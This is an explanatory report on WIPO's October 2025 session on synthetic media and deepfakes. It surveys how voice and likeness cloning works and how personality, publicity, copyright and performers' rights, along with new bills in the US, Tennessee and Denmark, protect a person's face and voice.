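# The WIPO Conversation session on synthetic media and deepfakes, October 2025

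## What was the session, and why did WIPO hold it?

The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) held a public meeting on synthetic media in Geneva on 28 and 29 October 2025. Synthetic media are images, video, audio or text that AI has generated or altered. WIPO is the United Nations agency for intellectual property (IP), which includes patents, trademarks, designs and copyright. WIPO (2025) counted 194 member states in July 2025. The meeting was the twelfth session of the WIPO Conversation on Intellectual Property and Frontier Technologies, a series that began in 2019.

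WIPO describes the Conversation as an open forum on how new technologies affect IP rights, meant to close an "information gap" in a fast-moving field. Speakers at the October 2025 session could propose a new right, oppose one or describe a court case in their own country, but the session had no power to adopt rules. Within WIPO, that is the job of standing committees of member states.

Most of the recent sessions had been about AI. The ninth, in March 2024, covered the data used to train AI models, and the tenth, that November, covered the models' output. The eleventh, in April 2025, dealt with copyright infrastructure, the mostly unseen systems that make copyright law work in practice, such as those for identifying works and paying their owners. All three sessions were mainly about works such as songs, pictures and texts. Synthetic media also raised questions about copying people. A singer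 whose voice is imitated in a song she never recorded may have no copyright claim, because the imitation copies her voice and not one of her songs.

WIPO gave two reasons for holding the session. Laws protecting a person's voice and likeness differed widely from country to country, and some stakeholders were asking for a new "digital replica right" to fill the gaps. WIPO left open whether IP was the best tool for the problem, and titled the last panel "Is IP the Future Way to Go?"

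The terms were not settled either. A deepfake is usually understood as realistic synthetic media showing a real person saying or doing something they did not say or do. A digital replica is a realistic computer-made copy of a real person's voice or likeness, whether or not the person agreed to it. Some of those involved instead distinguished the terms by purpose. Mathilde Pavis, a legal adviser who specialises in this area, used "deepfake" for abuse and "digital replica" for creative and commercial use. Pavis argued in *“Deepfakes”, “digital replicas” and performers’ rights* that the law still treats the technology as a criminal matter, although legitimate productions use it too. In its letter of invitation, WIPO similarly contrasted deepfakes with "legitimate purposes". This distinction is useful, but it depends on permission, which cannot be seen in the file itself. If a studio uses an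 actor's approved replica in a film the contract does not cover, the same replica becomes a deepfake under this distinction.

### How cloning works

Cloning a voice requires recordings of the target and a general speech model. The recordings can come from interviews, podcasts or social media clips, and public figures usually have hours of them online. The model, which a developer has already trained on a very large number of speakers, can turn written words into sound and vary the speaker. One way to fit it to a particular person is fine-tuning, which continues the training on the target's recordings until the model's internal settings shift towards that voice. A quicker method leaves the model unchanged and uses software to condense a short sample of the target's speech into numbers that describe the voice, which the model then uses as a guide. The user types or speaks a sentence and gets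 back audio of the target apparently saying it.

Generating faces works in much the same way, except that the software has to separate a person's appearance from their movement. It takes the appearance from photographs or footage. It copies the movement of the lips, eyes and head from someone else's filmed performance, or infers it from a soundtrack, and then generates frames that combine the two.

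Making a clone has become cheap because the expensive step, training the general model, happens once for all users. Each user then supplies a sample and pays for a little computing. The tools also now do work that used to require software skills. Pavis pointed to a 2025 update of Veo 3, Google's video generator, which turns a photograph into video and automatically handles lip movement, dialogue and facial expression.

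Pavis said that cloning produces data about the person's likeness and a fine-tuned model as well as the outputs. Pavis called this the "hidden assets" problem, since performers rarely control the model and may not know that it exists. Removing a video from a website leaves the model intact, so it can quickly be used to make another.

### Uses and harms

The speakers discussed legitimate uses at length. According to WIPO's news report, panellists talked about cheaper production for small creators, communication across languages (a film star can now dub a film in a language they do not speak) and historical archives brought to life. WIPO's *Program* (2025) adds restored voices and lifelike avatars. Pavis cited de-ageing in the films *Here* and *Indiana Jones*, the London concert show *ABBA Voyage*, H&M's AI-generated fashion models, and a digital Salvador Dalí at the Dalí Museum in Florida.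 These examples differ in how they are made and whether they copy a real person. *ABBA Voyage* relies on motion capture and animation rather than on a model anyone could run at home, and a generated fashion model need not copy a real person. Pavis also observed that teachers, employees and politicians are now being cloned, which extends the subject well beyond entertainment.

Synthetic media appeals to developing countries partly because of its cost. Oghomwen Rita Ohiro, a law lecturer at the University of Benin in Nigeria, spoke on the second day about teaching materials in local languages, simulated surgery for medical students and artificial patient records for training diagnostic software. In *Catalyzing Growth and Development*, Ohiro (2025) put the privacy protection of such records at 100%, which is too high because a generator trained on real patients' data can reproduce details about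 them.

The session covered harms ranging from theft to political misuse. Ohiro said that in 2024 criminals used a deepfake video call to trick a firm's employee into transferring $25 million. Pavis said the first widespread harm was sexual material depicting women and minors without their consent. WIPO also recorded warnings about identity theft, online abuse and the manipulation of evidence, but gave no estimate of how common these are.

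Ohiro's political example was Gabon in 2018. President Ali Bongo had been ill and out of sight for months when he appeared in a New Year video, looking so stiff that opponents called it a fake. Soldiers attempted a coup a week later. Nobody has shown that the video was synthetic, and Ohiro concluded that the mere possibility of a deepfake can do as much damage as a real one. A legal right over one's own face would not have helped in this case, because the man in the video was probably Bongo.

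Ohiro also objected to the scraping of Nigerian films and Afrobeats music to train foreign models without payment. That issue belongs more to the training-data debate of March 2024 than to deepfakes, and its return shows that the two topics were hard to separate.

### The two days

WIPO reported more than 1,700 participants. Daren Tang, its Director General, and Muhammad Kah, The Gambia's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, opened the meeting. A digital avatar of WIPO's head of frontier technologies then hosted a quiz. After that, Anderson Rocha, a digital forensics specialist at the University of Campinas in Brazil, explained how people make synthetic media and whether anyone can detect it.

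Four panels dealt with legal questions. The first covered law outside IP, such as privacy, consumer protection and anti-fraud rules, and the second covered IP itself. On the second day, the third panel discussed contracts, content moderation and lawsuits, and the fourth debated whether IP law should expand. Ohiro spoke between panels, as did Chijioke Okorie of the University of Pretoria, whose talk was on detection and labelling. The meeting closed with an open floor for governments and interest groups.

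Several speakers came from the film and technology industries, which matters for interpreting the session's result. Ben Sheffner of the Motion Picture Association, the film studios' American trade body, was on the final panel with William Patry, who had worked on copyright at Google until January 2023, according to WIPO's *Speakers Profiles* (2025). Scott Martin, a Paramount lawyer for 33 years, was on the panel about contracts. Tencent, the Chinese internet company, sent a vice-president of its legal department to the first panel, and two companies that sell AI avatars, Synthesia and DeepBrain AI, took part in the opening discussion of uses and risks.

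The performers' unions were on none of these panels. Pavis argued at length on the IP panel for stronger protection for performers, but as an independent adviser, not as their representative. Gabrielle Carteris of the International Federation of Actors and Duncan Crabtree-Ireland of SAG-AFTRA, the American screen actors' union, had places on the open floor, as did Victoriano Darias of IFPI, which represents record companies, and Sasha Moss of Google. WIPO scheduled fifteen speakers for the 75-minute open floor, or about five minutes each. Only two of them, from Kazakhstan and South Korea, were government officials, which is few for a UN body's meeting.

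Wolfram Weimer, Germany's Minister of State for Culture and the Media, delivered a five-minute keynote through a digital avatar of himself. WIPO's programme listed the speaker as "Waimatar" and misspelt the minister's name in the same way. According to WIPO, the avatar said that "AI should be designed to serve people, not replace them". The German newspaper taz reported that Weimer had created the avatar to take over his communication on social networks.

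The speech demonstrated the technology well, but it was a poor test of the law because Weimer had agreed to the copy and WIPO had announced it as one. Without his consent and the announcement, the same five-minute video would have been a deepfake of a serving minister, which is the case the lawyers had come to discuss.

### What the record can support

WIPO published the programme, speaker profiles, some speakers' slides and a news report, and its site has a recording of the webcast (Musiza, 2025). Musiza's *Event Report* also briefly describes the first panel, whose speakers compared civil, administrative and criminal remedies in Italy, the United States, China, the United Kingdom and Uruguay. The report comes from the University of Cape Town, where the panel's moderator, Caroline Ncube, teaches, so it is not fully independent. WIPO does not appear to have issued an official summary of the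 session.

The slides are the best evidence of what individual speakers argued, but as notes for a talk, they omit any qualifications made aloud and any replies from the rest of the panel. They also represent only the speakers' own views. Alexander Cuntz, who heads WIPO's section on the creative economy, spoke on the final panel, and even his *U.S. Publicity Rights* (Cuntz, 2025) carries a notice that the views are not those of WIPO or its member states. The lists of speakers also differ, since the profiles include Natalie Corthésy on the first panel but the final programme does not.

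The news report requires the most caution because it is the easiest to quote. In it, WIPO writes that "panelists agreed" that existing law offers a basis for dealing with synthetic media and that international collaboration remains essential. "Agreed" is WIPO's word. The panelists were half a dozen people speaking for themselves, including a lawyer for the film studios and a former lawyer for Google, and member states agreed to nothing. The statement is also mild enough that both a supporter and an opponent of a new right could accept it.

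The Conversation had no procedure for acting on proposals from the floor, even concrete ones. Seemantani Sharma of the Asia-Pacific Broadcasting Union suggested that WIPO lead the drafting of "Geneva Guidelines", a set of non-binding standards. In *Synthetic Media, Copyright, and Public Trust*, Sharma wanted them to encourage labels and watermarks and to clarify who owns synthetic material.

### What WIPO has done since

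The session on synthetic media, the twelfth in the WIPO Conversation, turned out to be the last. WIPO's *IP and Frontier Technologies* describes the Conversation in the past tense, with a total of twelve sessions and nearly 17,000 participants from 172 countries. WIPO has since divided the work.

The technical part went to the AI Infrastructure Interchange, which WIPO launched on 17 March 2026 (WIPO, 2026). It centres on a network of more than 90 experts from technology companies, rights holders, universities and elsewhere. WIPO's *Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Interchange (AIII) Launch Event* lists subjects including watermarking, fingerprinting (recognising media from its content) and standards for identifying works and crediting their makers. The project continues the eleventh session more than the twelfth. It could help to trace a fake, but it will not settle whether the person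 in the fake has a claim. The International Publishers Association's *WIPO to launch Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Interchange (AIII)* says that the project sets neither policy nor legal standards.

The policy discussion moved to a new annual event, the Global Forum on IP and AI, which first met on 9 and 10 November 2026. WIPO attributed the change to growing demand for more focused, member-state-driven talks on AI alone. Tang opened the forum by asking what the IP system should protect in an age of AI, how it could adapt faster, and how creators, developers and the public could arrive at workable licensing and payment, according to a Xinhua dispatch carried by 钛媒体's *首届知识产权和人工智能全球论坛聚焦治理新挑战*. Cloned voices remain on the agenda, and WIPO's *Global Forum on IP and AI* introduces the event with the story of a singer who discovers that an AI system has replicated her voice without consent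 or payment. But the two-day forum also covers patents, trademarks, designs and trade secrets, whereas the October 2025 session focused almost entirely on cases like hers.

The forum cannot make rules. WIPO reserves rule-making for the standing committees, and the AI work it lists for the copyright committee consists of information sessions. Anyone who wants an international rule on digital replicas would have to persuade member states to take it up there.

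## How far does existing law protect a person's face and voice?

A hypothetical case helps compare the existing rights. A singer has released forty songs. Without her consent, a producer she has never met downloads them, fine-tunes a voice model on them and uses it to generate the vocals for a new song whose tune and words he wrote. He releases the song on streaming services without her name or picture. It is not used in advertising, but it earns him royalties, and many listeners think the voice is hers. The singer wants the song removed.

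Some of the rights she might use protect identity and depend on whether people can recognise her in the song, which is easy to show here. Others protect recordings and depend on whether someone copied one. This is less clear, because the producer copied all forty recordings to build the model, but the song he released contains none of them.

### Personality rights

In a civil law country, the singer would probably start with personality rights. Paolo Catallozzi (2025), a judge at Italy's Supreme Court, explained in *Personality Rights* that they generally protect a person's dignity and identity, including the voice, rather than a financial interest. The singer would therefore not need to show that the song had cost her money. Common law countries have almost no rights under this name, and their nearest equivalent is privacy.

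Her claim would still have to outweigh the producer's freedom of expression. The European Convention on Human Rights protects private life in Article 8 and expression in Article 10, and Catallozzi listed five criteria for balancing them. They come from *Von Hannover v. Germany* (2012), a dispute over holiday photographs of Princess Caroline of Monaco. Judges consider whether the publication contributes to a debate of general interest; how well known the person is and what the report is about; the person's earlier conduct; the content, form and consequences of the publication; and the circumstances in which the photographer took the pictures.

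Most of these criteria can be adapted to a song. A love song adds less to public debate than a parody of the singer's politics would. Her fame weakens her claim, since public figures must tolerate more, but Catallozzi noted that personality rights are stronger against false statements of fact and unauthorised commercial use. The song earns money, and it arguably implies that she sang it. The last criterion has no obvious counterpart, because nobody intruded on her to get the material, which she had published herself.

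More generally, Catallozzi said that traditional claims are "difficult to fit" to synthetic media because people often make it without using an actual image of the person. Courts could extend existing rules to cover a generated likeness, or legislatures could write new ones, but he did not say which was better.

Chinese courts have applied existing law to deepfakes without needing a new right. *Deepfake Technology and the Law* (Mendis, Ducato and Ueno, 2025) reports that China's civil code protects the voice and likeness of every person, famous or not. The Beijing Internet Court held that an AI-generated voice infringed a voice actor's personality rights because the timbre was clearly recognisable. On that reasoning, it does not matter that the singer never sang the song, so China is one of the better places for her to sue.

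In a face-swapping case, however, the same court found no breach of image rights, because the public could not recognise the person in the generated portrait, but held that the defendant had broken China's data-protection law by processing the original video footage. This gives the singer a second claim, based on the material put into the model rather than its output. It also helps her with evidence, since Wanli Cai, the Chinese specialist whom Mendis and colleagues cite, warned that claimants struggle to prove that an AI system used their voice or face, whereas under the data-protection law the defendant has to prove compliance.

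### The right of publicity

In the United States the singer would rely on the right of publicity, which is state law and so varies by state. In *The Right of Publicity* (2025), Jonathan Faber, an American lawyer who specialises in the subject, counted 25 states with a statute and at least 22 other jurisdictions where courts have recognised the right. For infringement, he wrote, the defendant must have used some aspect of the claimant's identity without permission, in a way that makes the claimant identifiable, and the use must be likely to damage the commercial value of that identity.

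The singer can meet the first element even if the producer did not use her name or picture. Indiana's statute, which Faber used as his example, covers nine aspects of a person, including voice, gestures and mannerisms. She generally does not have to show that the imitation was false or deceived anyone, so a label reading "AI-generated" would not necessarily protect the producer from liability. Damage is harder to show. A star can argue that free imitations make her own voice worth less to licensees. A singer with two hundred followers has the same legal right, but her identity has little commercial value to damage.

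Faber concluded that existing law was flexible enough and that no "AI amendment" was necessary. His conclusion is persuasive for advertisements. In 1988 a federal appeals court let Bette Midler sue Ford over a commercial in which another singer imitated her, and using a voice clone instead probably would not have changed the result. But the judges limited their ruling to a well-known voice imitated "in order to sell a product", and an invented song in a cloned voice does not advertise another product. Indiana's broad statute exempts uses in musical compositions, films and literary works. The US Supreme Court's only decision on the right of publicity, *Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard Broadcasting* (1977), went against a television news programme rather than an advertiser, but the station had broadcast a human cannonball's entire real act. New York and Tennessee had amended their laws before Faber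 spoke, so legislators there evidently thought existing law was not flexible enough.

In several other countries, protection also depends partly on whether the use is commercial. Faber cited a Spanish law of 1982 that expressly covers the voice, but only against use for advertising, business or similar purposes. Japan's Supreme Court recognised a right of publicity in 2012, but ruled against the pop duo Pink Lady, who had sued a magazine for illustrating a diet article with their photograph. According to Mendis and colleagues, a use infringes the right only if it mainly exploits the celebrity's power to attract customers, and the magazine had a legitimate expressive purpose. The singer might do better than Pink Lady, since her voice may be the main reason anyone plays the song, though the producer would argue that people play it because they like the tune.

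The right of publicity also differs from personality rights in that most American states treat it as property, so the singer can sell it or leave it to her heirs. Faber pointed to Forbes's list of the highest-earning dead celebrities, which put Michael Jackson's 2024 earnings at $600 million, and attributed a measurable part of such income to publicity rights. Because the singer can sell the right, she can also lose it, for instance by signing it away in her first record contract. In Japan she cannot transfer it, and her family cannot invoke it after her death.

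### Trade marks and unfair competition

A trade mark is a sign that shows buyers where a product comes from. Faber noted that a person can register elements of their identity as trade marks if they use them consistently for that purpose. A name or catchphrase can work this way. A singing voice is less suitable because it changes with every song. The producer also has not put any registered sign on his track.

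A singer can rely on unfair competition law without registering anything. In 2021, South Korea added a clause protecting celebrities' identities to its Unfair Competition Prevention Act. The Ministry of Culture, Sports and Tourism of the Republic of Korea presented the clause to the session in *AI-Outputs in the media* (2025) as part of its framework for synthetic media. The clause covers a person's name, portrait, voice or signature if it is widely recognised in South Korea and has economic value. The defendant must have used it for their own business, without permission and contrary to fair commercial practice, and must have harmed the person's economic interests.

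A Korean star would have a good case against the producer. A backing singer would fail the first condition, and so might a foreign star whom few Koreans know. A fan who uploaded the song for free would probably not count as running a business. The clause is narrow because the Act is meant to keep trade orderly and protects people only incidentally. Mendis and colleagues describe proposals for a separate Korean right in one's portrait, which suggests that some Koreans also find the clause too narrow.

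### Voice cloning in the Indian courts

India has no statute on the subject, but its judges have gone further than most to protect a person's face and voice. The leading decision is the Bombay High Court's *Arijit Singh Versus Codible Ventures LLP and Ors* (2024). Singh is one of India's most popular playback singers, who record the songs that film actors mime. He sued 38 defendants. He claimed that someone had uploaded 456 of his songs to an AI platform so that any user could turn text, speech or an audio file into his voice. On another site, a user could paste in a YouTube link and get the track back in Singh's voice. Other defendants made tutorials on cloning his voice, sold mugs and T-shirts with his face on them, or registered his name as a web address.

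Justice R. I. Chagla applied a three-part test: the claimant must be a celebrity, must be identifiable from the unauthorised use, and must show that the use was for commercial gain. He found all three on a first view of the evidence. He also held that merely offering a tool that converts any voice into a celebrity's, without permission, violates the celebrity's personality rights. This holding matters most for the invented case because it covers the model as well as the songs. He wrote that freedom of speech allows "critique and commentary" but not commercial exploitation of a celebrity's persona.

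The order of 26 July 2024 barred the defendants from using Singh's name, voice, likeness, vocal style or manner of singing, but was otherwise cautious. Chagla had the two web addresses locked but did not hand them to Singh. He told the tutorial makers to cut every reference to Singh, but let the rest of their videos stay up. He ordered the removal of the web pages Singh had listed, and struck out wording that would have covered all infringing content the defendants had uploaded.

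Dipak Parmar, the Indian lawyer who presented the case in Geneva, had written in WIPO's magazine that Singh "sued and won a landmark case". Parmar's *AI voice cloning* (2025) also accurately calls the decision an "ad-interim order". Chagla heard only Singh's side, expressly reached only provisional views and set the order to expire on 3 September 2024 unless extended. The order is good evidence of how an Indian judge will react to a cloned voice, but no defendant had yet challenged its reasoning.

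Other judges have nevertheless built on it. Parmar's slides for the session, *Litigation on Voice Cloning in India* (Parmar, 2025), trace the line of cases from a 2010 case about dolls that sang like the pop star Daler Mehndi to a 2025 injunction against deepfakes of the spiritual leader Sri Sri Ravi Shankar. Also in 2025, the Bombay court relied on the Singh order to protect the singer Asha Bhosle against a company that allegedly offered clones of her voice. The court's order, also interim, required the company and two sellers to surrender infringing copies for destruction, according to Bar and Bench's *Bombay High Court protects Asha Bhosle’s personality rights against AI misuse*.

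If the invented singer were famous in India, she would probably get her injunction. The royalties would count as commercial gain, and Chagla quoted a 1994 Supreme Court judgment under which using a person's name or likeness without consent can violate privacy even for "non-advertising" purposes. A free upload should fail his third condition, which requires commercial gain. Yet the injunction he granted is wider than that test, covering use for commercial gain, personal gain "and/or otherwise". Read literally, its ban on copying Singh's vocal style would also apply to a human impressionist.

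Verma (2026) writes in *Borrowed Clothes* that in almost any week of 2026 a film star, cricketer or television personality was in the Delhi High Court with the same complaint. Indian statutes never name personality rights, as the article's subtitle points out. In *When Personality Rights Become Shortcut To Restrain Speech*, Hasan and Sara (2026) report that the court is now examining these cases, and ask how the law should separate a person's identity from other people's expression. Indian protection is strong but loosely defined until a court answers that question after hearing both sides.

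### Copyright

Copyright gives the singer very little protection against the song. Yeyoung Chang (2025), a professor of intellectual property law at Dokkyo University in Japan, explained that copyright protects original expression, not ideas, methods or style. To prove infringement, a claimant must show that the defendant had access to a work and produced something substantially similar. The producer clearly had access to forty songs, but his tune and words resemble none of them, and copyright in a recording does not cover the timbre of the voice. Copyright does not protect faces either, although a photographer may own the rights in a portrait.

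She could instead challenge the copying used to train the model, but Chang saw practical obstacles there too. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a developer trained on a particular work. Even when they can, the right claimant may be hard to identify. Chang gave the example of a celebrity whose likeness comes from numerous paparazzi pictures, where each photographer might have a claim but the celebrity might not. The singer may face a similar problem if her record company owns the recordings, because the company could then sue over them or license the training itself, even if she objects.

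### Performers' rights

Performers' rights look like a better fit, because they belong to the person who sang, famous or not, and exist alongside the author's copyright. Pavis called them both the best and the worst framework for protecting performers in the age of AI. In their favor, much of the world already shares them through treaties of 1961, 1996 and 2012. They cover performers' financial interests and reputation, include exceptions for free expression, and are not tied to any particular technology.

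Performers' rights cover the recording of a performance, so they do not stop anyone from imitating the performer. For most of their history this was sensible, since it left impressionists and tribute bands free to work. But the law also treats a digital clone as an imitation, even though it is made from the performer's recordings and may be indistinguishable from them.

Some speakers were more hopeful, and said that performers' rights under the WIPO Beijing Treaty on Audiovisual Performances, adopted on 24 June 2012, might help with digital replicas in entertainment and advertising, according to WIPO's news report. The treaty's text supports this only in part. It protects performances fixed in "moving images", so it would not help a singer whose voice was taken from audio tracks. She would need the WIPO Performances and Phonograms Treaty of 1996, which covers sound recordings in similar terms.

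Both treaties let performers control the reproduction of "their performances" once recorded, in any manner or form, but the invented song contains no performance of hers. Performers can also object to distortions or modifications that would harm their reputation, but only those of their own performances. The Beijing Treaty adds that using new technology does not in itself count as a modification, and that the harm to reputation must be objective and substantial.

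If the producer had run another woman's recording through the model instead of writing a new song, as the website in the Singh case allowed, the track would have kept her timing and phrasing and replaced only the sound of her voice. She could argue that he had reproduced and distorted her performance, but the singer whose voice listeners hear would still have no claim to the track.

The treaties are more useful in two other situations. The first is when someone changes the face or the words in real footage of an actor. The result still contains the actor's recorded performance, so the Beijing Treaty applies much as the hopeful speakers suggested. The second is when someone builds a model. Under statements that the negotiators attached to both treaties, storing a protected performance in digital form is a reproduction, so the producer needed permission to store the forty songs unless a national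 exception covered it. This is probably the singer's best treaty argument, but it concerns the files the producer collected, and Pavis considers it unsettled whether training itself infringes performers' rights.

Actors can also lose their economic rights to a film's producer. Article 12 of the Beijing Treaty lets a country provide that these rights pass to the producer once an actor has agreed to be filmed, unless their contract says otherwise. The producer could then hold the right the actor needs to challenge anyone who clones them, including the producer. The actor keeps the right to object to harmful distortions, although Pavis warned that such moral rights help only where national law makes them broad and does not let performers waive them. The 1996 treaty has no equivalent to Article 12, so singers are better off than actors until they sign a contract that transfers their economic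 rights.

Contracts are also where Pavis's "hidden assets" problem causes the most trouble. If the singer had worked for the producer for a day, he could have lawfully recorded her, fine-tuned a model on the session and released the agreed song. After the job was over and the fee paid, he would still have a model that could sing anything in her voice. Pavis asked whether older contracts that transfer "all rights, in perpetuity" cover this use, but had no settled answer. In another part of *Deepfake technology and the law* (2025), Mendis, Ducato and Ueno relay an example from Liam Budd of Equity, the British performers' union. Someone had trained a clone of Stephen Fry's voice on his recordings of the seven Harry Potter books without his knowledge.

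Pavis wanted lawmakers to state explicitly that performers' rights cover replicas and to guard against unfair contracts. The 1996 treaty would allow this, since its negotiators recorded that countries may give performers more protection than it requires. But the singer could enforce an extended right only if she knew about the model. European data-protection law would let her ask the man what data he holds on her, but she would have to know to ask him.

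## Should there be a new right against digital replicas?

The invented singer's case was weak in the United States because the producer put her cloned voice in a song rather than an advertisement. Ben Sheffner, the film studios' lawyer on the final panel, argued for a new right because of the same problem. Sheffner (2025), in *Practical Considerations in a New IP Right*, said that publicity laws generally reach only advertising, merchandise and other commercial uses, and that some expressly exempt creative works. His example was a California statute that exempts plays, books, songs, films and television programmes. He concluded that the law could no longer exempt such works completely, because replicas now appear in them.

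The example supports his argument less than it seems to, because California amended its statute protecting dead celebrities in 2024 to cover digital replicas of them in films and sound recordings. The gap remains for living people and in states that have not changed their laws, but the amendment suggests that states can close it without Congress.

Sheffner also wanted wide exceptions. Nobody would need consent for news, documentaries, commentary, satire, "fleeting or negligible" uses, or films based on real lives, even fictionalised ones. His examples were *Forrest Gump*, whose hero meets dead presidents, and *For All Mankind*, a television series about an alternative space race. Studios would therefore keep most of their freedom to make films about real people, but anyone who cloned an actor to play an invented character would need the actor's consent.

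### What actors had won by contract

American screen actors already had similar terms in a 2023 agreement between their union, SAG-AFTRA, and the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers, which bargains for the studios. Sheffner summed it up as "consent, compensation, control". The agreement covered both replicas that a studio made with the actor's participation during a job and "independently created" replicas, which a studio builds from existing material. Studios did not need consent to use independently created replicas for comment, criticism, scholarship, satire, parody, docudrama, history or biography.

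The agreement also dealt with synthetic performers, which are generated characters that don't copy any particular person. A studio that used one in place of a human actor had to notify the union and give it a chance to bargain. A replica right could not provide this protection, because no one has been copied whose consent the studio could seek.

A contract binds only those who sign it, so the agreement would not have stopped the producer who cloned the singer. The main American bill, the NO FAKES Act, would bind everyone, with exceptions similar to those in the agreement. It would hold outsiders to rules the studios have already largely accepted, which helps explain why both the studios and the union endorse it.

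Sheffner listed other endorsers, including the American record industry's trade body, OpenAI, IBM and Google. WIPO does not appear to have published written versions of the open-floor statements by SAG-AFTRA, Google, the International Federation of Actors, IFPI and Creative Commons, or any slides from William Patry, who was on the final panel with Sheffner.

### The models

New York's 2020 law protects dead performers. As Faber explained, it defines a digital replica as a computer-generated performance that the person never gave, but realistic enough that a reasonable observer would think they had. Nobody may use one as a fictional character in a scripted film, or to perform a song live, if the public is likely to believe that the rights owner authorised it. A conspicuous disclaimer in the credits removes liability, except for sexually explicit material. The law therefore targets false beliefs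 about permission more than copying.

Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 goes further. It followed "Heart on My Sleeve", a 2023 song with fake vocals by Drake and the Weeknd. The Act gives every individual a property right in their name, photograph, voice and likeness in any medium, and its definition of "voice" includes a simulation. Anyone who knowingly makes an unauthorised voice or likeness available to the public is liable, and so is anyone who offers a tool whose primary purpose is to produce one. The Bombay court took similar action against toolmakers in the Singh case.

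The NO FAKES bill would create a federal IP right in a person's voice and visual likeness. It would cover only "highly realistic" replicas, not cartoons. The definition includes performances that never happened and real ones altered in their "fundamental character", so it could apply to a new song in a singer's voice or a real interview edited to change what the person said.

Denmark's bill would add two rights to its Copyright Act. Teilmann-Lock (2025) presented the text to the session in *Copyright extension*. Section 65a would forbid sharing realistic digital imitations of a performer's artistic performance without consent. The bill would also extend performers' rights to entertainers whose acts are not performances of a work, such as many circus performers.

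Section 73a would apply the same rule to imitations of anyone's physical characteristics, including the voice, whether or not the person is famous or the use is commercial. World IP Review's *Denmark targets AI deepfakes with landmark personality rights bill* describes the right as automatic. *Copyright or personality rights?* (Melian Pérez and Herrerías Castro, 2026) points out that the right would cover only sharing, so a person could still make a deepfake and keep it private.

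| | Who is protected | Term after death | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 2020 | Dead performers | 40 years | Uses with a conspicuous disclaimer |
| Tennessee, 2024 | Everyone | 10 years, then for as long as commercial use continues | News, comment, satire and similar uses that the US Constitution protects |
| NO FAKES bill | Everyone | Up to 70 years | News, commentary, satire, documentary, biography, fleeting uses |
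| Danish section 65a | Performers who are citizens or residents of the European Economic Area | 50 years | No satire clause of its own |
| Danish section 73a | Everyone, including foreigners | 50 years | Satire, parody and social criticism, unless the imitation is seriously harmful misinformation |

The periods of protection after death follow no obvious principle. A dead person's dignity might justify protection while close relatives are alive, but 70 years is closer to a copyright term. A Dutch proposal of July 2025, which Teilmann-Lock also described, would likewise protect people for 70 years after death. It would cover only fakes that someone might mistake for authentic.

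In New York, a disclaimer can make an unauthorised replica lawful. Denmark's Section 73a contains no such rule, so a Danish user who labelled a realistic video of a neighbour "AI-generated" would still need the neighbour's consent.

### Where the bills stand

Teilmann-Lock's slides gave 31 March 2026 as the Danish law's start date, but it did not take effect then. According to Kulturministeriet, the Danish culture ministry, nine parties, including the three then in government, had agreed on the plan in June 2025. The first draft, *Forslag til Lov om ændring af lov om ophavsret*, contained the March date, but the version that Denmark sent to the European Commission for comment changed it to 1 July. *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026), an EU publication from IP Helpdesk, still described the text as a draft on 1 June 2026.

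Zenia Stampe, the culture minister, introduced the bill in parliament on 8 October 2026 and hoped it could take effect at New Year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026).

US senators introduced the NO FAKES bill in July 2024. It did not pass that year, and its sponsors reintroduced it in 2025. When Sheffner spoke in October 2025, negotiations continued over notice and takedown and the "safe harbor" that would shield platforms from liability. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses.

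### Would a federal right weaken state law?

Faber, who considered publicity law flexible enough already, also objected that the NO FAKES bill did not seem to take state publicity rights into account. He said its pre-emption provisions, under which federal law would displace state law, could cause problems for the New York and Tennessee statutes.

The bill addresses part of this objection. It preserves any state claim over digital replicas that was available on 2 January 2025, and both statutes are older than that. But states would have less room to go further, which is a drawback because they have done most of the experimenting so far. The benefit would be a more uniform rule, which should appeal to a studio that releases the same film in fifty states.

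### Is a face a matter for copyright?

In Europe, much of the dispute was about which area of law should provide the protection. Teilmann-Lock thought the Danish bill addressed an "urgent and unmet need", but asked whether its subject was copyright at all. By the usual definition it is not, because a face is not an original creation. Performers' rights do not require originality, but Melian Pérez and Herrerías Castro argue that these rights protect what a performer has done, not a personal attribute such as a voice. They therefore accept section 65a as an extension of performers' rights and object only to section 73a.

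According to Karttunen's briefing for the European Parliament, *The Danish approach to copyright and deepfakes*, the Danish authorities acknowledge in the notes to the draft that section 73a is not meant as a new copyright for citizens, even though it would be in the Copyright Act. The stated aim is to give anyone a clear legal basis for getting an imitation removed from social media.

Copyright encourages people to trade in what it protects, which is a more serious objection to using it against deepfakes than untidiness. Bernt Hugenholtz, a Dutch copyright scholar, called the Danish and Dutch plans the right idea in the wrong legal framework. Folketinget's *Kulturudvalget (KUU) Alm. del* (2025) contains a question to the Danish minister, based on Hugenholtz's criticism, about why a bill against sharing deepfakes should use a body of law that traditionally supports sharing through licences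 and payment. Melian Pérez and Herrerías Castro fear that deepfakes could become a "licensing opportunity".

The *2024 Brace Lecture* (2025) made a similar argument about American bills, warning that a market approach could strip people of control over their own voices and likenesses. An actor, especially early in a career, might license a replica too broadly and then have to watch it say things the actor dislikes. NO FAKES would limit this risk by barring living people from selling the right outright and capping an adult's licence at ten years, though ten years is still a long time in an acting career.

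*Copyrighting Voice and Image* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) explains that European personality rights are traditionally not transferable. A right modelled on performers' rights would therefore be a bigger change in Europe than in the United States.

### Does Denmark need another law?

Karttunen also asks whether new rights are needed beyond existing ones. Denmark's Criminal Code already covers identity theft and some sexual deepfakes, and its marketing law covers the commercial use of a person's image. Some experts would rather improve enforcement.

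A German case supports them. The dubbing artist Manfred Lehmann sued after a YouTube channel used an AI copy of his voice to narrate its videos. According to Melian Pérez and Herrerías Castro, the Berlin Regional Court found that the channel's operator had violated his right to his own voice. The judges considered whether a substantial part of the audience would believe that Lehmann had authorised the videos, and found it irrelevant that the voice was artificial.

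Melian Pérez and Herrerías Castro would rely on a law like Spain's 1982 act on honour, privacy and image. But that act protects the voice only against commercial use, so it is a poor fit for a cloned voice in a prank or a political fake. Denmark has a similar gap, since its marketing law does not cover non-commercial imitations and victims have to rely on general liability rules.

Section 73a would fill that gap and make complaints simpler. EU law requires anyone who reports illegal content to a platform to explain precisely why it is illegal, and "This is me and I did not consent" is easier to write than an argument drawn from several statutes. This is the best reason for the Danish right, and it matters most to people who cannot afford a lawyer.

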